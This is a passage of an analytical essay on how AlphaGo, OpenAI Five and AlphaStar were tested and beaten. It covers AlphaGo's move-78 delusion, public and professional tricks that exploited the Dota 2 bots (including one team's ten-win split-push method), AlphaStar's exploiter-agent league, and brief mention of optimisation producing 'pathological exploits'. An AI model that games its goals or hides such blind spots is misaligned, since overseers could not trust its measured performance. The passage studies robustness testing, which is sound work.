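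The strange moves after move 87 may have had a different cause from the mistake at move 79. During the second game Thore Graepel, one of the developers, told viewers that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. When it is ahead, it gives up points it doesn't need, so its moves can look lazy. When it is behind, it doesn't try to keep the score close and may choose a move that works only if the opponent makes a blunder that a person would hardly expect from Lee. This would explain why AlphaGo played oddly even after its estimate of its chance of winning had fallen, whereas the mistake at move 79 came while the estimate was still high.

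### Which part of AlphaGo failed

Maddison said after the match that the team could not easily separate the weaknesses that had led to the loss. Three months later, Huang showed a slide of possible causes in a talk, each followed by a question mark. One was the horizon effect, where the right answer lies too deep in the search tree. Another was a weakness in the value network, whose training data had too few similar positions. Move 78's tiny probability suggests a further cause, that the search never seriously examined the move before Lee played it.

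This last explanation fits how AlphaGo got into trouble, but not what happened next. Once Lee had played the move, the search started from the new position, so it no longer mattered how unlikely the move had seemed. Yet AlphaGo answered wrongly, and its estimated chance of winning stayed high for several more moves.

The value network's error has the most direct evidence, since the network itself produced the 70% estimate. The horizon effect is compatible with this explanation. A search that followed every important line to a clear result would have made up for the bad estimate, and AlphaGo would not have needed to search so far if the network had judged the position correctly. The collapse at move 87 also fits the horizon effect, in which a loss becomes visible only as play approaches it. A shortage of similar training positions would explain why the network was wrong, but the evidence for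 this is indirect, namely that further training seems to have fixed the fault.

The team did not favor one cause over the others in any of these accounts. By 2020 Silver was attributing delusions in general to a combination of the human training data, the search and the learning algorithm.

Two accounts suggest that a better move 79 would have left AlphaGo ahead. According to the forum summary, Huang said that the then-current version of AlphaGo answered move 78 correctly. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead in the continuation, though its brief note gives no figures. After the game, one developer in the film reasons that AlphaGo can't really have been winning if it couldn't convert its lead, but a player can lose a winning position by choosing the wrong reply.

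Lee's move may therefore have been an excellent choice against AlphaGo without being sound against perfect play. In this way it resembles anti-computer chess, although Lee apparently did not intend it that way, since he said it was the only move he could see.

### What more training repaired

As the forum member understood Huang's talk, DeepMind's remedy was mostly more training. Silver has explained that when self-play reaches a position the program wrongly rates as winning, the program loses the game, and training lowers its estimate for similar positions. He argued that a system with many sources of error can remove them only if it can correct itself in this way. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play, beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

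When the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether correcting one error might create others, Silver said that it does. He argued that the program still moves towards perfect play overall, and cited a theoretical guarantee that if a program could store a separate value for every position, self-improvement would eventually reach the best strategy against a perfect opponent. But Go has far too many positions to store. A network uses the same weights for all of them, so training that corrects its estimate for one position can worsen its estimate for another.

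Silver also predicted that AlphaZero's algorithm, run with more computing power, would beat the existing program 100–0, and that this could happen again every few years for the rest of his life. If he is right, each version has weaknesses that its successor can exploit in every game, even if no person can find them.

DeepMind had also given the newer AlphaGo the position after move 78, and it found the right reply. The Deep Blue team made the same kind of check when it reran its test positions. The result is good evidence that DeepMind had repaired the known failure, but much weaker evidence about other delusions. Someone in Huang's audience asked how many more holes of this kind the network contained, but the summary doesn't include an answer.

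AlphaGo Master, a later version, won 60 fast online games against professionals and lost none. If delusions had still occurred in a fifth of its games, and it had lost each of those games, the chance of such a record would have been 0.8⁶⁰, or less than two in a million. The fault must have become rarer or harder to exploit.

Master's 60 straight wins can't show whether the weakness Lee exposed had been fixed or Master's opponents had failed to find it. Lee spent many minutes on move 78, and Master's opponents had no comparable time to look for a move like it. Players trying to win a fast game also have little reason to aim for strange positions. A run of 60 wins is also consistent with a loss rate of about 5%, and people later beat KataGo, a stronger program than the AlphaGo of 2016, by using a weakness that a machine had discovered.

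### Whether invention and failure have one source

One possible reading of moves 37 and 78 is that the same quality lets AlphaGo invent and makes it fail. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, argues more generally that the same process of optimisation produces both breakthroughs and pathological exploits. Training rewards whatever works, so it may settle on something that no person would have tried.

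AlphaGo Zero's openings suggest how this could happen in Go. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the joseki, the standard sequences that people play in the corners, then dropped some in favour of its own. Top players have since adopted some of AlphaGo Zero's sequences. But once the program stops playing a sequence, the positions that follow it no longer appear in the training games, which could leave the program unprepared for an opponent who still plays that sequence. The frozen agent that Timbers and colleagues beat had probably lost its knowledge of early passing in a similar way.

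For the AlphaGo that played in Seoul, however, the claim is less convincing. Most of the exploits that Dharna and colleagues describe involve a badly specified goal, where a program earns its reward in a way its designers didn't want. AlphaGo had a clear goal, to win, and it lost the fourth game. The two results also came from different parts of the program. Move 37 came from a search that examined an improbable move and found that it led to good positions. After move 78, the value network gave a false estimate and the search did not correct it.

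Silver's list of causes is also evidence that AlphaGo's delusions had more than one source. He named the human games as one of them, in which case some delusions came from imitation rather than invention. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, invented more and was much stronger, which is hard to explain if greater inventiveness always brings more failures. The comparison would be more persuasive if Silver had given a rate of delusions for AlphaGo Zero, because its 100–0 score against an older AlphaGo does not rule out a blind spot that the older program never exploited.

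The evidence better supports the more modest claim that people watching may be unable to tell an invention from a failure during the game. In the fifth game AlphaGo played White, and at move 58 it made an exchange after which a group of its stones died. Many of the live commentators had already spotted a problem for Black in that part of the board. The developers were convinced they were watching another delusion, and Silver says they believed this until the last few moves.

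*Game 5* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016) reviews the game using AlphaGo's data. Fan called the exchange foolish for anyone seeking the best move, but wrote that AlphaGo, playing White, was not behind and that the dead stones later helped it make a large profit at the bottom of the board. AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 56% at move 26, over 70% by move 68 and 92% by move 144. Lee resigned at move 280.

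Fan concluded that AlphaGo had not been confused in game 5 the way it was in game 4, because its estimated chance of winning barely changed when the stones died. This is weak evidence on its own, since the estimate had also stayed high after move 78 of game 4, when the program was confused. Only the rest of game 5 showed that the estimate was right this time. Silver concluded from the game that designers should trust a system once its judgement is better than theirs. Following that rule at move 79 of game 4, two days earlier, would have led them to trust an estimate of 70% in a game that AlphaGo lost.

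## OpenAI Five: a test open to the public

Before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, DeepMind had one professional searching for the program's faults. The research company OpenAI also tested its agents for the video game Dota 2 against professionals, but in April 2019 it opened the strongest, OpenAI Five, to the public for four days. Human teams lost 7,215 games and won 42, and one team won ten of those 42.

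In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each player controls a hero with its own abilities. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along the lanes towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Players collect gold and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A team wins by destroying the enemy's main building, the Ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, according to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so it has to guess much of what the opponent is doing.

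### Tricks against the first bot

OpenAI's first agent for Dota 2 played a smaller version of the game, with one hero on each side. It played several professionals in August 2017, during the week of The International, the game's world championship. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), it lost one of its three games against the professional player Pajkatt. He had bought a magic wand unusually early. The wand collects charges when an opponent casts spells, and the player can turn those charges into health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight that it would normally have won, then healed himself. The bot was good at judging fights, but it had never trained against an early wand.

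The developers added Pajkatt's choice of items to the list used in training and continued training the bot. Three days later, the bot won 6–0 against Sumail, the professional whom earlier opponents had expected to find its weakness. Sumail noticed that it cast its spells from outside his field of view, which stops an opponent's wand from charging. OpenAI's developers had not known about this rule, but the bot had learned in further training to use it against the wand, the item that had beaten it.

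Sumail called the bot unbeatable. OpenAI then set it up at the event and let players try to beat it by any means, and over more than 1,000 games they found three kinds of trick that worked:

- A player could walk past the bot's creeps as they appeared and get them to give chase. Dozens of creeps ended up following the player around the map, and the bot's undefended tower eventually fell.
- Two cheap items made a player's hero much faster than the bot's at the start, fast enough for an early kill. The player then needed only one more.
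- Very skilled players could kill the bot at the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

OpenAI does not say how many games the players won. It expected to be able to fix each fault as it had with the wand, by adding the situation to training. But it did not think this would be enough for the full five-against-five game, where an agent would constantly meet situations that nobody had thought to add.

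### From The International to the world champions

OpenAI Five, the agent for the full game, started training in June 2018. On 5 August it played a team of commentators and former professionals. OpenAI (2018) reports that the agent won the first two games. For the third, the developers let the audience choose the agent's heroes, and the audience deliberately picked a bad combination. Before the game began, the agent's network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%, and it lost. Unlike AlphaGo's value network, which failed to detect a bad position after move 78, this network detected that its team was bad.

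The agent showed faults even in the games it won. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes a human player blocking the path of one of the agent's heroes with a spell called Fissure. The hero stood still until it died. Human players also escaped several times by turning invisible, and the agent did little to stop them. OpenAI already knew about this problem.

The International followed two weeks later. The agent lost to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, and then to a team of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) mentions a late rule change that gave each team a single courier, a unit that delivers items, which could die. In earlier games, each of the agent's heroes had its own indestructible courier, which let the heroes keep attacking without going home to recover. The agent had trained under the new rule for only six days,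 but OpenAI did not blame the change for the losses.

The agent may also have lost because it played long games poorly. All five of its losses in August 2018 took more than 35 minutes, while its three wins against professional-level teams took less than 25. Berner and colleagues write that early versions relied on large group fights, which won games quickly if the agent gained an early lead but left it no way to recover from falling behind. By October the agent could win games lasting 48 minutes, and it did not lose another match game to professionals.

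| Date | Opponent | Agent's wins | Agent's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then Chinese professionals | 0 | 2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

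OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement to eight times as much training. By the time it beat OG, the agent had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota against itself, and it won 99.9% of games against the version that had lost at The International.

### Seventeen heroes and fast reactions

OpenAI Five was a learned agent that did not use tree search. Five copies of one network each controlled a hero. Each copy received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, 7.5 times a second, and the program sampled each action from the network's probabilities. Each hero made about 20,000 choices in a game, so a winning method could not depend on one exact sequence of moves.

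Hand-written rules, rather than learning, determined which items OpenAI Five bought, which it kept ready for use, which abilities it improved and how it steered the courier. In a question session on Reddit during the public test, a developer posting as nadipity said the agent often used up an item as soon as it arrived because of the rules for supplies. Another developer suspected it dropped several wards (devices for watching part of the map) in one spot just to make room for something better. A third thought its use of wards had been much better the previous August, which would mean that it got worse at one skill while getting stronger overall.

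The agent played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and it could not use items that give a player several units to control. A participant in the Reddit session objected that this was only a small part of Dota. Seventeen heroes make 6,188 possible teams of five, which is 0.0037% of the roughly 167.5 million that 117 heroes make. After beating OG with this pool, OpenAI's developers saw little more to gain from competition. Another participant argued that the agent needed only time to learn the remaining heroes. In a small experiment by Berner and colleagues, using 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20%. But when OpenAI tried to expand the real agent's pool to 25 before the OG match, its play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players, well short of professional standard. OpenAI had not yet investigated why, but suggested that the network might be too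 small, or that the new heroes might need more training or better-matched opponents.

Players also objected to the agent's speed. Its reaction time varied between 167 and 267 milliseconds and averaged 217. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests, and accept that people are probably slower during a real game. The Reddit critic was more concerned with the agent's consistency than with its average. One hero's stunning spell takes 300 milliseconds to cast, which is longer than the agent's slowest reaction, so the agent can block the spell every time it has the right item ready, which no person can do reliably.

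The last objection concerned how the agent saw the game. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* explains that the agent took its information from a programming interface, so it did not have to look around the map or estimate an enemy's health by eye. OpenAI replied that it wanted to study strategy, not vision, and that drawing the screen for every training game would have needed many times more computing power. Berner and colleagues concede that the agent saw everything visible at once while a person has to click through it, but they don't believe this biased the comparison much, though they give no measurement to support this. Dotabuff (2019), a Dota statistics site, attributed the agent's win over OG mostly to correct split-second decisions and exact calculation of damage.

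Because of its speed and arithmetic, the agent will usually beat a team that tries to outfight it, whether or not its strategy is sound. Players in the public event therefore had to avoid fighting to test the strategy.

### Four days in the Arena

OpenAI ran the public test, which it called the Arena, from 18 to 21 April 2019. Its stated purpose was to find out how far people could exploit the agent or reliably beat it. Irpan (2019), writing on his blog the day after the OG match, expected somebody to find a trick that the agent handled badly. He allowed that the agent might be too good, like AlphaGo Master with its 60 straight wins, but pointed out that the public would play far more than 60 games. Unlike the people who later played DeepMind's AlphaStar, which competed anonymously, Arena players knew they were facing a machine and could try things that make no sense against a person.

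WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* says that OpenAI switched off the agent's learning, so that every team faced the same version. Berner and colleagues report that the training run ended on 22 April, the day after the Arena closed. Both accounts can be true if training continued on a separate copy.

The agent played 3,193 teams in 7,257 competitive games:

| Result | Games |
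|---|---|
| Agent won a game played to the end | 4,075 |
| Humans abandoned the game, counted as an agent win | 3,140 |
| Agent lost | 42 |

Teams played an average of 2.3 games each, so most had little chance to probe the program for weaknesses. Most of the 7,257 games were therefore closer to exhibition matches than to adversarial tests.

GamesBeat reports that it took 459 games and just over six hours for anyone to beat OpenAI Five. According to ONE Esports, the first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, in a 45-minute game. Altogether, 29 teams won at least once, and one of them won ten games in a row.

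Berner and colleagues confirm the totals, but they do not mention the 459 games, the ten-win team or its method. Those details come from the press, which got some figures wrong. WIN.gg reports 42 winning teams, but 42 is the number of games that teams won. GamesBeat reports 4,075 wins for the agent and a success rate of 99.4%, but only the rate includes the abandoned games.

### How one team won ten games

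The team's method was split-pushing, which means attacking in several lanes at once instead of gathering for a fight. People use it against each other too. ONE Esports describes how it worked against OpenAI Five:

1. The players spread out over the lanes and refused to join team fights, where the agent was strongest.
2. They killed the agent's creeps before these could reach the human base. Dota makes buildings much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby, a rule known as backdoor protection. The agent's heroes could still march on the base as a group, but without creeps they made slow progress against its buildings.
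3. Meanwhile the human players attacked the agent's own buildings. If its heroes came to stop them, they turned invisible and escaped, then returned later.
4. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had cleared the way to the Ancient, they destroyed it quickly, because the agent did not react in time to defend it.

This plan doesn't require the humans to win a fight. It resembles the first trick against the 2017 bot, in which the tower fell while the creeps were elsewhere.

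The agent's training may explain why it coped so badly. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. All of these opponents had learned in the same way, and the agent relied heavily on large group battles. When the developers noticed that its heroes tended to stay together in a single lane, they began penalising heroes that left randomly assigned lanes, but a later experiment indicated that the penalty had made little difference. The agent may therefore have met few opponents that avoided fighting for a whole game, though nobody has published a count of such games.

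Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote on Twitter that the hand-written parts would not improve with training, but that the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility. It had been slow to learn this. PC Gamer had described the weakness eight months earlier, and in that time the agent had gone from losing to professionals to beating the world champions.

Brockman also told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-written bots. Most of the 115 people who beat the agent were in the game's highest rank, which supports him on how hard it was to beat. But a method that is hard to carry out can still work every time for a team that has mastered it.

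### Estimating the loss rate

The agent lost 42 of 7,257 games, or 0.58%. Excluding abandoned games, it lost 42 of 4,117, or 1.02%. Excluding them assumes the agent would have lost them at the same rate as the finished games, which would add about 32 losses. That is probably too many, because people mostly abandoned games they were losing. Some left before play began because they disliked the choice of heroes, and those games are not evidence of how well the agent plays.

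A 95% confidence interval shows how much a rate might be off through chance alone. If we repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simplest formula, where p is the observed rate and n the number of games, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For all games this gives 0.58% ± 0.17%, or roughly 0.40% to 0.75%. For finished games it gives 1.02% ± 0.31%, or 0.71% to 1.33%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for rare events, gives slightly higher intervals of 0.43–0.78% and 0.76–1.38%. Excluding abandoned games raises the estimate by 0.44 percentage points, which is more than either margin of error.

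Both intervals are based on the assumptions that the agent has the same chance of losing every game and that the result of one game doesn't affect the chances in another. To apply the rate to future games, we must also assume that future opponents will play as the Arena's teams did.

### The rule of three

The formula above breaks down when the agent has not lost at all. With p = 0 it gives an interval of zero width, as though a few wins proved the agent perfect. We can instead ask how high the true loss rate could be before a clean record became implausible. If the agent loses each game with probability p, independently, the chance of no losses in n games is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

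(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three. AlphaGo Master played 60 games without a loss, so the upper bound on its loss rate is 3/60, or 5%. For OpenAI Five's first 459 Arena games, the bound is about 0.65%, just above its eventual loss rate of 0.58%.

The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for the two games against OG, because 3/2 is more than 1. Solving (1 − p)² = 0.05 instead gives an upper bound of 78% on the agent's chance of losing a game. An agent that lost three-quarters of its games to OG would still win two in a row about 6% of the time. The 12 straight wins against professionals from October onwards lower the bound to 22%, but that calculation treats several versions of the agent and four teams as if they were the same. The matches were good evidence that the agent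 had become much stronger since August 2018, but weak evidence about how often it would lose.

### When players learn from each other

The Arena's games were not independent. Teams that won could play again in the same way, and WIN.gg reports that they did. Players also compared methods on Reddit and on chat servers set up for the purpose. The 29 winning teams had 145 places in total, but only 115 people beat the agent, so some players probably won with more than one team.

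The timing of the losses is only weak evidence of learning. With a constant loss rate of 0.58%, the agent would win its first 459 games about 7% of the time. WIN.gg counted three winning teams in the first 1,000 games. If each had won once by then, the loss rate rose from 0.3% in those games to 0.62% afterwards. But even at a constant rate, there would be about a one in six chance of three or fewer losses in the first 1,000 games.

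The ten straight wins are much harder to attribute to luck. If every team had a 1.02% chance in every game, a given team would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of winning ten in a row. Even a team strong enough to win a fifth of its games would do it only once in ten million attempts. We can also apply the rule of three to the humans' losses. Ten games are again too few for the shortcut, but the exact calculation puts the upper bound on their loss rate at 26%, so the team was probably winning at least 74% of the time. This estimate is somewhat generous, because we chose the team for having the best record of more than 3,000, but the agent clearly lost to it far more than 1% of the time.

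One correction is to treat teams, rather than games, as independent. If games were independent, the number of losses would typically vary randomly by about the square root of 42, or 6.5. To treat teams as independent, we square each team's number of wins, add up the squares and take the square root of the total. The ten-win team contributes 100, and the other 28 winning teams, which shared 32 wins, add at least 40. The square root of 140 is about 12, so the margin of error nearly doubles, and the interval for all games widens from 0.40–0.75% to about 0.26–0.90%. Even this is too narrow, because teams also learned from one another.

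No correction of this kind can tell us what would have happened if the Arena had stayed open. The average loss rate depends on how many opponents know a winning method:

average loss rate = f × w + (1 − f) × u

Here f is the share of games in which the opponent uses the method, w is the agent's loss rate in those games, and u is its loss rate in the others. If w is 75%, u is 0.4% and one game in 500 uses the method, the average loss rate is about 0.55%, close to what OpenAI measured. If the method spreads to one game in five, the average rises to about 15%, even though the agent has not changed. Someone who saw only the 0.55% figure would have no reason to expect that rise.

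The average win rate of 99.4% against the public also doesn't measure how OpenAI Five would do against stronger opponents. After the Arena, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch under the final rules, and it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the two sides have equal chances, the value of the game is 0.5. OpenAI Five scored less than 0.02 against Rerun, so its exploitability was at least 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5.

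Rerun won because it was a better player all round, and almost any agent will lose heavily to a much stronger one. We can learn more about blind spots from the ten-win team, because there is no sign that its players were better than OG. They beat the agent by keeping it out of the fights it had trained for. OpenAI shut the agent down the day after the Arena closed, so the team could never try the method on a version that had trained against it.

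## AlphaStar: weakness-seeking opponents in training and anonymous games

OpenAI Five had probably trained against few opponents that avoided fighting. DeepMind tried to prevent such gaps in AlphaStar, its agent for the video game StarCraft II, by training other agents to look for its weaknesses. Unlike OpenAI, which used a public Arena, DeepMind then tested AlphaStar by entering it anonymously in ordinary online games.

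In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers, then gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. The game runs in real time, and players see enemy units only when their own units are near. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) estimate that a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. AlphaStar's network first learned to imitate human games, then improved by playing other agents. AlphaStar did not use tree search, and it sampled each action from the probabilities its network assigned.

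### Ten wins in private

In December 2018 AlphaStar played two professionals in matches that DeepMind kept secret until the following month. It beat Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, 5–0 on 12 December and Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0 a week later (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. TLO normally plays Zerg, but MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, according to DeepMind's post announcing the results, *AlphaStar* (2019).

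DeepMind drew a different agent for each game from a mixture of the strongest agents in training, so neither man faced the same one twice. Some agents built masses of Stalkers, ground units that can teleport short distances, while another preferred Disruptors, which fire a slow explosive charge. MaNa therefore had little chance to use what he learned in one game in the next. Even if we treat the five agents as one, its five straight wins are consistent with a loss rate of up to 45%.

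The agents' style was also new to MaNa, who said afterwards that he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. Fortune (2019) quotes a Twitter user who defended him, saying that it is very difficult to face such an opponent without previous experience.

### MaNa's win in the live game

MaNa played AlphaStar again on 24 January 2019, during the broadcast in which DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins. Synced (2019) reports that he quickly spotted a shortcoming. The agent had built an army mostly of Stalkers. MaNa kept flying a warp prism, a transport aircraft, into its base to attack from behind. The agent brought its Stalkers home and chased the transport in one group, but the transport flew off and came back.

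*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a news report with a forum discussion below it, describes the end of the game, in which MaNa scouted carefully and built an overpowering army of Immortals, heavily armoured units that are strong against Stalkers. One viewer there thought the agent had been ahead before the harassment, with a much better income and a larger army, but then "got stuck really bad". It could have split its Stalkers to trap the transport but did not.

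DeepMind had changed the agent for this game. The December agents could see everything visible on the map at once, but the new agent saw about one screen at a time and had to use actions to move its camera. It had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. MaNa had already played AlphaStar five times and had had a month to think about those games.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss: the agent could not manage the camera, it had trained too little, or AlphaStar had been easy to exploit all along and MaNa had now worked out how. He favours the first two, partly because the new agent seemed less willing to split its forces and less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map. The camera did make the game harder for AlphaStar, cutting an imitation-trained agent's win rate against the strongest built-in program that Vinyals and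 colleagues tested from 96% to 87%.

On the other hand, DeepMind's internal ratings put the new agent almost level with one that saw the whole map. But these ratings came from games between AlphaStar agents, so, as with version 18 of AlphaGo, they might not reveal a weakness the agents shared. Distinguishing between the explanations would have required MaNa to try the same harassment against one of the December agents.

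### The dispute over speed

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute in the December matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. Critics replied that a player with a low average can still act very fast in short bursts. Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?* quotes Ars Technica's calculation that DeepMind's limits seemed to allow 50 actions in one second. It also quotes Aleksi Pietikäinen, who argued that the agent was winning specifically because of superhuman execution. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

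Korzekwa checked what each side was doing during its fastest bursts. In the second game, MaNa's fastest five seconds, at 615 actions per minute, came early, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving new orders. AlphaStar's fastest five seconds, at 495, came in battle, and its actions were precise. In a sample of games between professionals, peaks during combat were mostly between 200 and 350, and Korzekwa could not confidently identify any above 450. AlphaStar reached almost 500 in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that speed probably had a substantial effect on the result, and his analysis is more convincing than DeepMind's comparison of averages.

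For its next test, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October post announcing the results, explains that the game's statistics can count each of these as up to three actions. The limit therefore still allows bursts of up to about 790 actions per minute by that count. When playing Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions per minute and peaked at 587, while human players averaged 165 and peaked at 1,814. The human peaks are hard to interpret because players can produce very high counts by holding down a key. TLO said that AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman, but he had advised DeepMind on the restrictions and is one of the paper's authors.

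Speed may also affect what an agent learns. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that halving the limit barely changed the agent's rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, while doubling it lowered the rating to 1,411. They suggest the faster agent spent more of its training refining control of individual units and less learning varied strategies.

### Why self-play can go round in cycles

Some StarCraft II strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Immortals beat Stalkers, Stalkers beat flying units called Void Rays, and Void Rays beat Immortals, which can't shoot upwards. Suppose an agent that favours Stalkers trains only against its latest version. It learns to build Immortals, then Void Rays, then Stalkers again, so each version beats the one before it, but after three rounds the agent has returned to its original strategy.

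One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against all its earlier versions equally often. This prevents cycles in theory, but the agent wastes many games on opponents it already beats. It can also ignore a serious weakness that few opponents exploit. If only one of 900 opponents beats the agent every time, those losses make up only about 0.1% of its training games.

DeepMind's alternative was to choose difficult opponents more often. The probability that agent A plays the frozen agent B is

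P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C), with f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

Here x_B is A's chance of beating B, the sum covers every available opponent C, and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. If A beats three opponents in 95%, 80% and 30% of games, and p is 2, the values of f are 0.0025, 0.04 and 0.49. A then plays the third opponent about 92% of the time and the first about 0.5%. A stops playing any opponent it always beats.

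Vinyals and colleagues compared the methods using only Protoss agents on one map:

| Opponents in training | Rating against test agents | Lowest win rate against an earlier version, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All earlier versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Earlier versions, difficult ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half difficult earlier ones | 1,540 | 71% |

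Plain self-play was rated almost as highly as the best method, but ratings measure average-case performance. Only the last column shows that its agent typically lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself.

### The league

Choosing difficult opponents helps only if training produces them. DeepMind therefore trained a league of 12 agents, four for each race. All of them started as networks trained to imitate players in 971,000 human games.

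1. Each race had one main agent, the kind that DeepMind would eventually test. It played 35% of its games against current main agents and 50% against frozen agents from the whole league, with difficult ones chosen more often. The other 15% were against frozen main agents that it had forgotten how to beat and exploiters that had attacked the main agents.
2. Each race had one main exploiter, which tried to beat the current main agents. If it won fewer than 20% of its games, it could practise against their earlier versions, mostly ones near its own level, because an agent that always loses has little to learn from. Once it beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or ran out of time, DeepMind's system added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to its imitation-trained starting point.
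3. Each race had two league exploiters, which played frozen agents from the whole league and looked for strategies that none of them could beat. The system froze and added copies in a similar way, but reset the exploiter only a quarter of the time.
4. The system also added frozen copies of the main agents at regular intervals, but never reset the main agents themselves. They had to keep training against the strategies that the exploiters had found.

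After 44 days, the league contained almost 900 frozen agents. An exploiter's strategy could fail against every other opponent and still be useful if it revealed a weakness in a main agent. A main exploiter is a kind of trained adversary, but its target keeps learning, unlike the frozen version of KataGo that researchers later attacked.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the exploiters' effect by removing them in their smaller experiment. Main agents trained without exploiters were rated 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Under the paper's rating formula, this 284-point gain means that the agent trained with both types would win about two in three games against the agent trained with neither. The paper's normal approximation to the formula puts the figure nearer three in four.

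They also measured how exploitable each league was by letting it choose its best mixture of agents against another league's best mixture. The score improved from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. This change is much larger than the change in ratings, as we would expect if exploiters mainly improve worst-case performance.

But the opponents used for the ratings included league exploiters from the full training run, so the experiment partly measured how well training against exploiters prepares an agent to play other exploiters. No people took part, and the results come from one race on one map.

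In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted a rock-paper-scissors cycle only if each agent beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found around 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents were mostly improving rather than cycling.

The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which the researchers take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. That may be right, but the exploiters were repeatedly reset to imitating human play while the main agents kept everything they had learned, so weaknesses that take a long time to find could have survived. The main agents also did better against 17 separately trained strategies, including an early attack with cannons, but people had chosen those strategies because they already knew about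 them.

### Ninety games on the public ladder

In July 2019 DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder, the ranked online system that matches players of similar strength. Players could choose whether to take part, and most did. Those who agreed might meet AlphaStar under an anonymous account name without being told. The final version played 90 games and won 61:

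| AlphaStar's race | Wins | Rating | Players rated below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the ladder's highest league, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. A version trained only to imitate people had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players.

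The win rate of 68% is not comparable with OpenAI Five's 99.4%, because the ladder deliberately finds opponents who are hard to beat. The ratings allow for this, using the formula

chance of winning ≈ Φ((r − r′) / 568)

Here r and r′ are the ratings of the player and the opponent, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the rating gap into a probability. When Vinyals and colleagues applied their method to TLO's latest 200 games, they got a rating of 6,334. The formula gives AlphaStar's Protoss agent a 46% chance of beating a player with that rating. But with only 30 games for each race, chance could move AlphaStar's ratings by roughly 250 to 300 points in either direction. The comparison therefore does not establish whether the agent or TLO is better, though it suggests that the restricted agent was much closer to professional players than the 10–0 score in December implied.

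### What anonymity gains and loses

Anonymity makes ordinary play more likely, because people who don't know they are facing a machine have no reason to try special tricks or give up early. In Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, David Silver, who co-led the project, said the team wanted a blind experiment to see how well this pool of people performed against AlphaStar.

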